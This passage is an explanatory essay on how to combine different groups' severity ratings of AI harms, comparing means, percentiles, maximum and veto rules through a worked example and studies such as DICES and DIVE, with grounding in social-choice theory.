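# Mean, maximum or veto: how to combine people's judgments of how severe an AI harm is

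## Severity judgments, groups and the rules that combine them

AI developers, online platforms and regulators often have to judge how bad a harm is before they can decide what to do about it. One common method is to ask people to read a description of the harm and score its severity. Their scores differ, sometimes by a lot, but the decision-maker needs one answer because it must either release a feature or hold it back. An aggregation rule turns the scores into one result. The most familiar rule takes the average. Others take the middle score, take the score of whichever group rates the harm worst, or allow any single group to block the feature.

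The choice of rule matters most when a large majority finds a harm minor and a small group finds it grave. Murdoch University's *How AI is creating a new form of tech colonialism* describes a case that plausibly fits. Adobe's stock-image platform hosted AI-generated pictures presented as showing Indigenous Australians, and some of the figures had random body markings with no cultural meaning. Critics, including Indigenous artists and human rights advocates, objected that the pictures disregard what traditional markings mean in First Nations cultures, a problem that someone from outside those cultures might not notice.

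Culture is only one source of such gaps. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2025), in *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?*, interviewed twelve people about ordinary online content that distressed them because of a phobia, a trauma or a life event. For a woman who had recently miscarried, that content was a friend's pregnancy announcement. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups judged some items unsafe that the majority had labelled safe.

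### What a severity judgment measures

A severity judgment is a person's (the rater's) rating of how bad a described harm is, given that it happens. The rating excludes likelihood, which risk rules treat separately. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which contains the EU AI Act's definitions, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it almost the same way, but uses "magnitude of harm" instead of "severity".

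Severity and likelihood are easy to mix up. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks. The experts assigned probabilities to five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Two of the risks, dangerous AI capabilities and competitive races between developers or states, had the same mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, yet the experts gave the first a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm within five years and the second 16.6%. Such a mean includes likelihood, whereas a severity judgment leaves it out, because the description fixes the outcome and the rater only says how bad that outcome is.

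People seem able to separate how severe a harm is from how often it occurs, at least roughly. Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, had 52 people, 40 of them experts, rank 20 kinds of harmful content by severity. How often a kind of content appears did not affect its ranking. For example, participants ranked child exploitation above spam, although spam is far more common. Many participants did consider how many people a single event harms. If a description doesn't give this number, raters may each imagine a different one and so score different events.

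A group's rating of a harm also differs from the harm the group suffers. People may rate a harm as grave even if it will never affect them, and the people it does affect may not be among the raters. NIST notes that the communities an AI system harms are not always its direct users. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, define the harm a person suffers without using ratings. Roughly, it is how far an action leaves the person below a default level of well-being or the level another available action would have brought, whichever is lower. In their example, a diner with only $5 in cash tips the waiter $1. On a scale where a $100 tip counts as 1, the waiter suffers a harm of 0.04.

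A severity judgment is an opinion, and interviews by Scheuerman and colleagues give some idea of how people form it. Participants switched between the viewpoints of the person a harm targets and someone who only sees it. Twenty-two drew on their own experiences. One industry expert ranked hard drug sales as the least severe harm, reasoning that buyers know what they are doing, while a woman who belonged to groups for mothers of addicts ranked them as highly severe.

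### From many raters to one result

A group is a set of raters whom the decision-maker treats as a unit, such as people of one country, ethnicity or age band, or the people targeted by the harm. The group score is a single number that summarizes the group's severity judgments, usually their average.

*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) defines an aggregation rule as a function from a list of individual judgments to one collective judgment. Its examples include averaging and quantile rules, better known as percentile rules. A quantile rule puts the *n* judgments in ascending order and takes the one at position *p* times *n*, rounded up to a whole number, where *p* is a chosen fraction between 0 and 1. The median and the maximum are both quantile rules, with *p* at 0.5 and 1 respectively. Under a veto rule, one group's refusal blocks the option whatever the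 other groups say, and there is no combined score.

When raters come in groups, one rule turns the ratings inside each group into a group score, and another turns the group scores into a result. The two rules can differ. Suppose that three quarters of a group rate a harm at 2 and the rest rate it at 10. The group score could be the mean (4), the median (2) or the highest rating (10). "Take the maximum" is therefore an incomplete instruction, because the maximum of the group averages can be much lower than the maximum of all individual ratings.

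Work on AI already uses this structure. *APPA* (2026) presents a method for training a language model on the preferences of several groups. It averages each group's results over all test questions, then reports the mean and minimum of those averages across groups. Higher scores are better, so the minimum is the score of the group that the model serves worst.

*Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare* (Liang and Lu, 2024) combines the two steps in one formula, again with high numbers as good. The formula passes each group's average well-being through a rising curve φ, multiplies the result by the group's share of the population, and adds up the products. If φ is a straight line, the formula ranks options by the population-weighted mean, which is the average of group scores weighted by population share. If φ flattens as well-being rises, the badly off count for more. With the square root as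 φ, two people at 2 and 2 do better than two people at 1 and 3, although both pairs add up to 4. In the limit, as the curve bends more and more sharply, only the worst-off matter. On a severity scale, where high numbers are bad, the counterpart is the maximum rule, which takes the highest group score as the result.

Some rules are hybrids. Beckers and colleagues add up the harm to everyone, then add a fixed penalty if any group that the decision-maker named in advance has an average harm above the overall average by a set margin.

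Two related problems involve much of the same arithmetic as combining people's judgments. The first is combining different types of harm. The AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 categories, such as psychological harm, with five levels in each, and a language model assigns the levels from incident reports. Reducing the 13 levels to one requires deciding how much financial loss is as bad as a given psychological injury. Saeri and colleagues faced this difficulty with their top level, which covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses and the global collapse of democracy, and they concede that these may not be equally bad. This difficulty arises even with a single rater, so it is separate from the problem of combining several people's ratings of the same harm.

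The second is to combine the scores of automated judges, which are language models that grade the output of other models. *RoPoLL*, a method that *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026) discusses, replaces the mean of these scores with a kind of median, because a few corrupted scores can shift a mean arbitrarily far. This makes sense if there is one underlying score to recover and the stray judge is wrong. It also made sense in Francis Galton's example, which Dietrich and List retell, where around 800 visitors to a fair guessed the weight of an ox. Their median guess of 1,207 pounds was very close to the true weight of 1,198.

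A harm may have no true severity for people's judgments to estimate. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, make the corresponding point about language models trained on human feedback. When the people giving feedback inherently disagree, fitting one score to their judgments is a collective choice as well as an estimate, and it fixes trade-offs between their values whether or not anyone intended it to.

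### Five groups and two harms

An invented population of five groups, who rate two harms on a scale from 0 to 10, shows how the rules differ.

| Group | Share of population | Score for harm X | Score for harm Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48% | 2 | 4.8 |
| B | 22% | 3 | 4.8 |
| C | 15% | 3 | 4.8 |
| D | 9% | 4 | 4.8 |
| E | 6% | 9 | 4.8 |

Like the stock-image case, harm X is minor to most people and grave to a few. Everybody agrees that harm Y is middling. This example assumes that everyone in a group gives the same score, so only the rule for combining scores across groups affects the result. It also assumes full comparability, meaning that a 4 from group D stands for the same severity as a 4 from any other group, which may well not be true of real scores.

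For Y the arithmetic is trivial, since every mean, percentile and maximum of identical scores is 4.8. For X the population-weighted mean is

0.48 × 2 + 0.22 × 3 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.09 × 4 + 0.06 × 9 = 2.97.

The equal-weight mean, which counts every group equally regardless of size, is (2 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 9) / 5 = 4.2. It is higher because E now has 20% of the weight instead of 6%.

The percentiles can be read from a line of 100 people ordered by their rating of X. The first 48 give it a 2, the next 37 a 3, the next nine a 4 and the last six a 9. The 50th person gives the median, 3. The 90th gives 4 and the 95th gives 9. The rating jumps from 4 to 9 between the 94th and 95th person, where group E begins. If a decision-maker ranked the five group scores instead of the individual people, the 90th percentile would be the fifth and last score, which is 9 rather than 4.

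Turning a result into a decision requires an action threshold, the combined severity at which the decision-maker must act, for example by withholding the feature. NIST has a related concept, risk tolerance, which is an organisation's readiness to bear a risk to achieve its objectives. NIST leaves the level to the organisation. Veto rules instead need a refusal line, the severity above which a group says it does not accept the harm. Here, the action threshold is 5 and every group's refusal line is 7.

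| Rule | Result for X | Result for Y | Feature with harm X | Which harm ranks as worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population-weighted mean | 2.97 | 4.8 | released | Y |
| Equal-weight mean | 4.2 | 4.8 | released | Y |
| Median | 3 | 4.8 | released | Y |
| 90th percentile | 4 | 4.8 | released | Y |
| 95th percentile | 9 | 4.8 | withheld | X |
| Maximum rule | 9 | 4.8 | withheld | X |
| Veto rule | E refuses | no group refuses | withheld | no ranking |

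X passes under both means, the median and the 90th percentile. It fails under the 95th percentile and the maximum, and E blocks it under the veto rule because E's rating of 9 is above the refusal line. Y is below both lines and passes under every rule.

The last column matters for a decision-maker who has to choose which harm to fix first. Y is the worse harm by either mean, and 94% of the population would agree, since every group except E scores Y above X. By the maximum, X is worse by a wide margin. The choice of rule can also change the release decision. With an action threshold of 4.5 instead of 5, the feature with harm Y would be withheld and the one with harm X released under either mean, while both would be withheld under the maximum rule.

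Some of these results also depend on how the decision-maker divides people into groups. Suppose it merges D and E into one group with 15% of the population. The average rating of X in the merged group is (9 × 4 + 6 × 9) / 15 = 6. The population-weighted mean stays at 2.97, because it is the average over all people, however they are grouped. The equal-weight mean drops from 4.2 to 3.5 and the maximum from 9 to 6. No individual has changed their mind about X, but there is no longer a veto because the merged group's score is below the refusal line of 7.

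## How far groups disagree, and what their scores can be used for

Unlike the five invented groups in the running example, real groups disagree internally as well as with each other, and their scores may not be comparable.

### Gaps between countries

*Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 1,696 Facebook users, about 200 each in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. The survey covered 66 kinds of harmful content, from clickbait to child exploitation imagery. Each participant saw a random half of them as short scenarios, such as a post calling people from a certain country insects. For each scenario, participants named the fine the poster should pay and the sum Facebook should spend to remove the post before other content. The severity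 score was the average of the two answers, after some adjustments.

No two countries produced the same ranking. For sexualized content about minors and for depictions of self-injury, the highest and lowest country rankings were 45 places apart. For 18 of the 66 kinds of harm, the gap was at least 33 places, or half the list. Marijuana sales, for instance, ranked high in Vietnam and Indonesia but low in the United States and Brazil.

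Countries agreed more about which content was most and least severe than about the content in between. Clickbait ranked last in six countries and second to last in the other two. This pattern is partly arithmetic, because content can only come near the top or bottom of the overall ranking if most countries place it there. Scores in the middle are also close together. In Jiang and colleagues' fitted curves, severity rises by only 1.5% (India) to 3.1% (Vietnam) from one rank to the next, and each country's score for one kind of content comes from around 100 people. Sampling error alone could probably move content in the middle by several places.

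The countries in Jiang and colleagues' study ranked the items in broadly similar orders, with large gaps on particular items. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the least similar pair, Egypt and Vietnam, had a rank correlation of 0.63, and India and the Philippines had 0.89. Jiang and colleagues write that the countries disagreed much more than they agreed, but these correlations seem to show milder disagreement.

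### Gaps within a country

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains judgments of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. In one part of the data, 104 raters in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations. They answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to 16 questions about matters such as harm, bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" counted as judging the conversation unsafe. DICES therefore has no severity scale. The natural score for a group is the share of its members who judged a conversation unsafe, which measures how many object, not how strongly.

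The best-known gap in these data concerns a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report that 36% of the White raters (about nine of 25) and 70% of the Black raters (about 16 of 23) called the conversation unsafe. They suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans may explain the difference. Raters within each group also disagreed with one another.

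The lynching conversation is an atypical example. Homan and colleagues analysed 1,340 conversations from the project, including a larger set with raters from India as well as the United States. After they controlled for gender, age and education, safety ratings did not clearly vary by race or ethnicity alone. Combinations of traits mattered more. South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either gender to see a problem, and East Asian women were less likely.

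Users' judgments also differ from those of specialists. Aroyo and colleagues compared the majority view of the 104 raters with labels from trust and safety experts and found disagreement on 34% of the conversations. The experts were stricter in most of these cases. They marked 30% of all conversations unsafe while the majority called them safe, and the reverse happened for 4%.

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIVE, a dataset of severity ratings for AI-generated images. Its 637 raters fall into 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. The dataset contains 1,000 pairs of a prompt and the image an AI system made from it. Each rater scored about 50 pairs on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "completely harmful".

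The differences between groups were statistically significant but often small. A randomly chosen woman's rating is higher than a randomly chosen man's with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Between Black and White raters, the largest ethnic gap, the probability was 0.57. Between the youngest and the oldest raters it was 0.503, which is significant only because the dataset has almost 32,000 responses. When raters were asked how harmful other people would find the image, the probabilities for gender and ethnicity fell to 0.52 and 0.53.

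Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) analyzed the data earlier in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* and reported average scores on a scale from 0 to 4. Women averaged 1.08 and men 0.85, while Black raters averaged 1.2 and White raters 0.77. The 0.43 gap between Black and White raters is about a tenth of the scale. In the running example, groups A and E are 70% of the scale apart on harm X, so E is far more extreme than any of these real groups is on average.

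But averages over 1,000 images can hide large gaps on a few of them. Rastogi and colleagues simulated ordinary safety tests by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 pairs that concerned bias, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups would each probably flag 24 to 28 that the other raters would pass. A decision-maker who looks only at average gaps would miss these cases, which are the ones where the choice of aggregation rule matters.

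### How much group membership explains

Group membership usually explains only a small part of the disagreement. In DIVE, overall agreement between raters was 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers chose images that had divided trained raters, so agreement on ordinary images may be higher. But people in the same group don't mostly agree with each other, which they would if group membership were the main source of disagreement.

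Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, measured how much group traits explain disagreement in DICES and two other datasets. No single trait, such as age or ethnicity, accounted for more than 6.2% of the variation in how people judged the same item. In DICES the highest figure was 1.7%. Overall agreement was 63% to 71%, and two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups. These figures are for one trait at a time, and combinations may explain more. In DIVE, young Black raters agreed with one another about 1.4 times as much as with everyone else, while the ratio for Black raters as a whole was 1.12.

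A group score can still be informative when membership says little about any one person. Wang and colleagues split a judgment into three parts:

judgment = average for the item + shift for the person's group + individual remainder.

Averaging the judgments of *n* people in a group leaves the group's shift unchanged but reduces the variance of the remainder to 1/*n* of its original value. With 100 raters, the typical size of the remainder is a tenth of what it is for one person, so a shift too small to see in individual answers can show up clearly.

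Disagreement inside groups also makes a high percentile over all raters differ from a maximum over group scores. The two rules looked alike in the running example because the 6% of people who rated harm X worst were exactly the members of group E. With real data, the people who give the worst ratings would come from several groups. For the lynching conversation, a high percentile over all raters would include the White raters who objected to it, whereas a maximum over group scores would use only the Black raters' 70%.

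### What the numbers mean

If two groups give different average scores, one may find the harm worse, or it may just use high numbers more freely. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, studied how the groups in DIVE use the scale. They measured two abilities. A group can order images if each step up its scale makes it more likely that the image is severe. It can discriminate between them if it tends to give severe images higher scores than mild ones, even if the small steps carry little information.

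Both measures need a reference that marks each image as safe or unsafe. When the reference was the verdict of trained raters, who follow written guidelines, Latinx and East Asian groups scored lowest on ordering but about as well as the others on discrimination. As East Asian raters' scores rose from 1 to 3, the chance that the trained raters had marked the image unsafe did not consistently rise. A two-point difference in East Asian raters' scores may therefore mean less than the same difference in other groups' scores, at least between 1 and 3.

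When Mishra and colleagues used the other crowd raters as the reference instead, the groups of Black raters now had the lowest values on both measures. Their explanation is that the guidelines may cover harms to historically marginalized groups better than the crowd's collective judgment does. A low value can thus reflect a different view of what is harmful rather than careless use of the scale. Mishra and colleagues advise against using the measures to exclude groups.

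These results limit what simple corrections can do. A common correction assumes that each group's scores are a shifted and stretched version of one shared scale, and undoes the shift and the stretch. It cannot repair a scale on which the step from 3 to 4 marks a much larger difference in severity than the step from 1 to 3. More complex models, such as item response theory models, estimate a common scale from everyone's answers. Mishra and colleagues object that such models treat a group's distinct view as error, because they assume that all raters perceive the same underlying quantity.

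The form of the question matters too, even within one country. Jiang and colleagues also asked their participants to rate how upsetting each kind of content was on a five-point scale. In the United States, the worst harm, child exploitation imagery, scored 4.68, which was 1.88 times the 2.48 for the mildest, clickbait. When the same people named sums of money, the ratio was almost 15. The five-point scale has a ceiling, so people who have called one thing extremely upsetting cannot give a higher score to something much worse.

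Neither ratio is the true one. The 1.88 depends on numbering the answers from 1 to 5, and numbering them from 0 to 4 would give about 2.5. The questions also differ, since someone can be mildly upset by something that deserves a large fine. Jiang and colleagues also adjusted the money answers. They capped the top 5%, because some people entered absurd amounts such as a fine of 10<sup>17</sup> dollars, and rescaled each person's answers to a common range. The comparison does show that equal steps on a rating form need not be equal steps in severity.

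### What each rule requires

Welfare economists faced the same problem when combining measures of people's well-being. In 1970, Amartya Sen proposed a framework for analyzing what information a rule uses from people's numerical evaluations to rank options. The standard test is to rewrite the numbers while preserving only the information one trusts. If the ranking changes, the rule depends on information one doesn't trust. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, credit Kevin Roberts with the best explanation of these rewritings.

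Two kinds of comparison between groups matter here. Levels are comparable if it makes sense to say that harm X is worse for group E (9) than harm Y is for group A (4.8). Differences are comparable if it makes sense to say that the 4.2 points by which E finds X worse than Y outweigh the 2.8 points by which A finds Y worse than X. In theory, either kind of comparison can be valid without the other.

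| Rule | What must be comparable between groups | Rewriting that cannot change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | differences | add a separate constant to each group's scores, and multiply all scores by one positive number |
| Percentiles and maximum | levels | put all scores through the same increasing curve |
| Veto | nothing | put each group's scores and its refusal line through an increasing curve of its own |

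d’Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, proved that the link between rules and information is tight. They required a rule to treat all individuals alike, to follow unanimous judgments, and to rank two options using only the evaluations of those two. If only differences are comparable, the sum is the one rule that qualifies, and for a fixed population the sum ranks options as the mean does. If only levels are comparable, and the rule must also ignore people who are indifferent between all options, two rules remain. One always favours the best-off, and a minimal fairness condition excludes it. The other is leximin, which looks at the worst-off first and moves to the next worst-off in case of a tie. It is the maximum rule with a tie-breaker.

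Summing scores is not valid if only their levels can be compared between groups, and leximin is not valid if only their differences can be compared. Kenneth Arrow showed that if neither can be compared, the only rule that ranks all options, follows unanimous judgments and considers two options at a time is dictatorship by one individual. A veto avoids this result because it doesn't produce a full ranking. It only separates harms that some group refuses from those that no group refuses, so each group only has to know whether a harm exceeds its own limit.

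### The running example on a different scale

The running example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that the scores of all five groups are comparable in level, but that nobody knows how large the steps are. Then one may replace each score *s* with 2 to the power *s*, so that each additional point doubles the severity. A 2 becomes 4, a 3 becomes 8, a 4 becomes 16, a 4.8 becomes 27.9 and a 9 becomes 512. Every score that was higher than another still is. The population-weighted mean for harm X is now

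0.48 × 4 + 0.22 × 8 + 0.15 × 8 + 0.09 × 16 + 0.06 × 512 = 37.0.

For harm Y it is 27.9.

| Rule | X and Y before | Worse harm before | X and Y after | Worse harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population-weighted mean | 2.97 and 4.8 | Y | 37.0 and 27.9 | X |
| Equal-weight mean | 4.2 and 4.8 | Y | 109.6 and 27.9 | X |
| Median | 3 and 4.8 | Y | 8 and 27.9 | Y |
| 90th percentile | 4 and 4.8 | Y | 16 and 27.9 | Y |
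| 95th percentile | 9 and 4.8 | X | 512 and 27.9 | X |
| Maximum rule | 9 and 4.8 | X | 512 and 27.9 | X |

Both means reverse their ranking, while the percentiles and the maximum keep theirs. An increasing curve keeps people in the same order, so the same person is at each percentile. But it changes the distances between scores, and a mean depends on those. Group E's share of the population-weighted mean for X rises from 18% before the change to 83% after it.

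Release decisions change as well. The action threshold of 5 becomes 32 on the new scale. The population-weighted mean of 37.0 is above it, so a decision-maker who uses the mean would now withhold the feature with harm X, which they would have released on the old scale. The percentiles and the maximum lead to the same decisions as before. So does the veto, since E's refusal line moves from 7 to 128 and E's score of 512 is still above it.

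The maximum has the opposite weakness. Suppose differences are comparable but levels are not, perhaps because E's members start from a higher number than everyone else. Subtracting 4.5 from both of E's scores gives 4.5 for X and 0.3 for Y. The population-weighted mean drops by 0.27 for both harms, so Y's mean is still 1.83 points higher. The maximum falls from 9 to 4.5 for X but stays at 4.8 for Y, so the maximum rule now ranks Y as worse, and the feature with harm X would be released.

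In practice, percentiles and maximums often require more than comparable levels, because calculating them involves averaging. With an even number of raters, the usual median is the average of the two middle scores. If those are 2 and 9 for one harm and 6 and 6 for another, the medians are 5.5 and 6. But if the scores are rescaled so that severity doubles with each point, the medians become 258 and 64, which reverses the ranking. A quantile rule of the kind Dietrich and List define avoids this because it always returns one of the actual scores.

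Group scores raise the same problem. Suppose half of the worst-affected group rates a harm at 1 and half at 9, while all its members rate another harm at 6. The first harm averages 5 and the second 6, so the second is worse. On the doubling scale, the averages are 257 and 64, so the first is worse. Taking the maximum of group averages therefore requires differences between scores to be comparable within each group, and levels to be comparable between groups. Using the group's median, taken as one actual score, would remove the requirement about differences, but it would also ignore how strongly the other half feels.

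It would be a mistake to choose the maximum just because comparing levels sounds less demanding than comparing differences. d'Aspremont and Gevers suspect that once comparisons between people are possible at all, any saving in information is illusory, and that the natural assumption is that both levels and differences are comparable. *Interpersonal level comparability implies comparability of utility differences* goes further and argues that, under some very general conditions, anyone who can compare levels can also compare differences. If that is right, the information for a mean exists whenever the information for a maximum does. But the numbers on a rating form may still not be on the right scale, and someone would then have to find the curve that converts them.

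### Making scores more comparable

One remedy is to anchor the scale by describing each level, as the AI Incident Tracker does with its five levels of harm. If a level means an injury that requires a hospital stay, two groups that choose it at least have the same event in mind. This is easier for injuries and financial losses than for insults to a tradition, where the description probably has to use a word such as "serious" that the groups may read differently. Anchors also don't make the steps between levels equal, but a mean would still treat the step from 1 to 2 as the same size as the step from 4 to 5.

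Another approach is to have all groups rate a few reference cases and adjust their other scores accordingly. Suppose groups A to D give a reference case a 3, while E gives it a 7.5. A decision-maker might conclude that E's scores run 4.5 points high and subtract 4.5 from all of them. This is the adjustment that reversed the maximum rule's ranking above. It is correct if everyone finds the reference case equally bad. If the case really is worse for E's members, the adjustment erases a real difference for the group that the maximum rule is meant to protect. The ratings would be the same in both situations, so the choice of reference case needs some other justification.

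Clickbait may not be a good reference case, even though all eight countries in the survey by Jiang and colleagues ranked it least or second least severe. People can agree that something is the mildest item on a list while disagreeing about how bad it is. A reference case must also mean the same thing everywhere, and Jiang and colleagues concede that their categories came from platforms in the United States and that some may not make sense to people elsewhere, even in a good translation.

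The third remedy is to rescale the answers. Jiang and colleagues had to do something of the kind, because their participants used eight currencies and had different ideas of what a large fine is. For each person, they applied the formula

rescaled answer = 550,000 × (answer − lowest answer) / (highest answer − lowest answer).

Each person's mildest harm gets 0 and their worst gets 550,000. This removes differences in currency and wealth, but it assumes that the worst harm on each person's list is equally bad. In this survey, the lists themselves differed because each participant saw a random half of the items.

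In the running example, this formula, with 1 in place of 550,000, gives harm Y a 1 and harm X a 0 in groups A to D, and the reverse in E. The population-weighted mean is 0.06 for X and 0.94 for Y. The maximum is 1 for both, because rescaling each group to its own range removes the differences in level that the maximum rule depends on. The rule can no longer distinguish a harm that one group rates at 9 from one that everybody rates at 4.8. The effect is extreme with only two harms, but in a longer list, all the harms that at least one group rates highest would still tie at 1.

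A decision-maker can also accept that comparisons between people are rough and check which conclusions still hold. *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) develops a theory in which some of these comparisons are settled and others remain open, and shows that even very weak assumptions can narrow the options considerably. A simple way to apply this to the running example is to vary the factor by which each point multiplies severity, instead of fixing it at 2. The population-weighted mean ranks Y as worse as long as the factor is below about 1.81, while the equal-weight mean does so only below about 1.18.

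The answers from the United States, where a rise of 2.2 points on the five-point scale went with an almost 15-fold rise in money, give a very rough idea of a realistic factor. If the relation is exponential and the five answers are spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 10, each point on the 0 to 10 scale multiplies severity by about 1.6. At that factor, Y is still the worse harm by the population-weighted mean, but X is worse by the equal-weight mean.

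## The mean: letting every judgment count

To calculate a mean, a decision-maker multiplies each group's score by a weight and adds up the products:

result = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + wₖ × sₖ,

where *s* is a group score, *w* is that group's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Harm X gets 2.97 with population shares as weights and 4.2 with equal weights. Group E, the 6% who rate X at 9, contributes 0.54 points to the first figure and 1.8 to the second. Counting groups equally means counting people unequally. A and E then have the same total weight, but A is eight times as large, so each member of E has eight times the influence of a member of A.

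Equal weights also make the result depend on how someone draws the groups. Merging D and E lowered the equal-weight mean, and splitting E raises it. If the decision-maker divides E into two groups of 3%, and both rate X at 9, the equal-weight mean is (2 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 9 + 9) / 6 = 5. This reaches the action threshold, so the decision-maker must withhold the feature. Splitting A instead gives 3.83. The population-weighted mean is 2.97 in every case. Anyone who uses equal weights needs to justify the list of groups without relying on the scores, and should probably fix the list before collecting the scores.

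### Harsanyi's argument from impartiality

The best-known argument for the mean comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) considered a person with an equal chance of ending up in anyone's place. On the standard theory, a rational person facing a risk multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the products. With equal chances, this sum is the arithmetic mean of everyone's utilities. In the running example, such a person has a 48% chance of being in group A and a 6% chance of being in group E, so the expected severity of X is 2.97. The argument therefore favours weighting groups by population. To get 4.2, the person would have to draw a group first and then one of its members. John Rawls rejected Harsanyi's reasoning and held that such a person would guard against the worst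 position.

Harsanyi also proved a theorem that doesn't involve an imaginary observer. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states its three premises, which concern lotteries over outcomes:

1. The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall follows expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk.
2. The ranking of lotteries by how good they are for each individual also follows it.
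3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

It follows that a sum of individual utilities can represent the overall ranking, even though none of the premises mentions addition. This is because expected utility is linear in the probabilities, both for each individual and overall, and the third premise makes the overall value depend only on the individual ones. The only way to build one linear quantity from others is to multiply each by a constant and add the results.

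Critics have questioned the first premise on grounds of fairness. Beckers and colleagues compare a policy that is certain to harm one particular person with one that gives each of *n* people a 1/*n* chance of the same harm. The expected harm is identical, but people find singling out one victim particularly troubling. If this reaction is right, the overall ranking of lotteries doesn't follow expected utility theory.

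Greaves reports that other critics object to the third premise because it defers to people's factual beliefs as well as their tastes. The same worry applies to severity judgments. A rater may score a leak of home addresses at 1 because they wrongly believe nobody could misuse an address. A mean gives this rating as much weight as an informed one.

The theorem also does not determine the weights. Each person's utility scale can be stretched without changing how that person ranks lotteries, so the "sum" may count some people more than others once their well-being is on a common scale. Greaves accepts this criticism. The theorem supports some weighted mean, but giving everyone equal weight requires a further argument, such as the one from equal chances.

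### Whether severity ratings are the right quantity

Harsanyi's theorems use von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which are derived from a person's choices between gambles. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, explains how such choices give meaning to differences between utilities. On a severity scale, this would mean that the step from 0 to 5 equals the step from 5 to 10 if the rater finds a guaranteed 5 exactly as bad as a coin toss between a 0 and a 10.

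Severity surveys don't usually ask about gambles, so nobody knows whether the ratings pass this test. They could fail it badly. If severity doubles with each point, as in the rescaled version of the running example, a certain 5 is only as bad as a 3% chance of a 10 and a 97% chance of a 0.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark doubted that even utilities from gambles are the right quantity to add up. They argued that such utilities describe choices under risk, and that Harsanyi gave no reason to think they measure well-being. If well-being is some curved function of these utilities, their sum is not a sum of well-being. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes that the philosopher John Broome calls a doubt of this kind "the standard objection". Greaves replies that the dispute is only about words, because "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory and Harsanyi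 was free to give it one.

This reply may successfully defend Harsanyi's argument, but it doesn't help justify averaging severity ratings, because a number on a rating form is a third quantity that the theorem doesn't cover. A decision-maker could define severity in terms of gambles, but would then have to ask raters about gambles.

Another mismatch is that Harsanyi's theorem adds up how good or bad an outcome is for each person, whereas a severity judgment can be about a harm to someone else. Suppose that harm X affects only the members of E, and that their rating of 9 correctly measures each member's loss. The average loss per person in the population is then 0.06 × 9 = 0.54. The other 2.43 points of the 2.97 come from the opinions of people who lose nothing. Averaging opinions may be a fair way to settle a public question, but the case for it would have to resemble the case for voting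 rather than Harsanyi's.

Harsanyi thought economists had greatly exaggerated the difficulty of comparing different people's ordinary pleasures and calamities, but he conceded that for cultural activities the obstacles may be insurmountable. His example is a group that claims to love an esoteric form of abstract art that does not move the observer. The distress of Indigenous Australians at fake body markings in stock images seems closer to this case than to an ordinary calamity such as a broken leg.

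### Sensitivity and stability

Some arguments for the mean don't depend on Harsanyi. One is that every rating affects the result. If E's members raised their score for X from 9 to 10, the population-weighted mean would rise by 0.06, while the median would stay at 3. If A's members lowered theirs from 2 to 1, the mean would fall by 0.48, while the maximum would stay at 9.

In these figures, a one-point change in group A changes the mean as much as a change from 1 to 9 in group E. Anyone who uses the population-weighted mean is therefore making the moral judgment that a slight relief for 48 people can offset a grave harm to six.

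The mean is also statistically stable. Suppose a survey reaches 100 people in proportion to the groups' sizes, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error (the typical sampling error) is 2/√100 = 0.2 for the population-weighted mean and about 0.26 for the equal-weight mean. For E's score, which is based on six people, it is 2/√6 = 0.82. A decision based on E's score alone is therefore subject to about four times as much sampling error as one based on the population-weighted mean.

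This advantage is limited. Sampling more of E's members would reduce the error in their score, and a precise estimate is of little use if it estimates the wrong thing. The mean is also stable only if the scale has a maximum or the answers are capped, as Jiang and colleagues capped their money answers. Otherwise, one absurdly high figure can outweigh all the others.

### The dilution objection

A grave harm to a small group may barely raise the mean. Even if E's members scored X at 10, the top of the scale, the population-weighted mean would be only 3.03. If they still score X at 9 and the other groups keep their relative sizes, E would have to make up about 38% of the population for the mean to reach the action threshold of 5.

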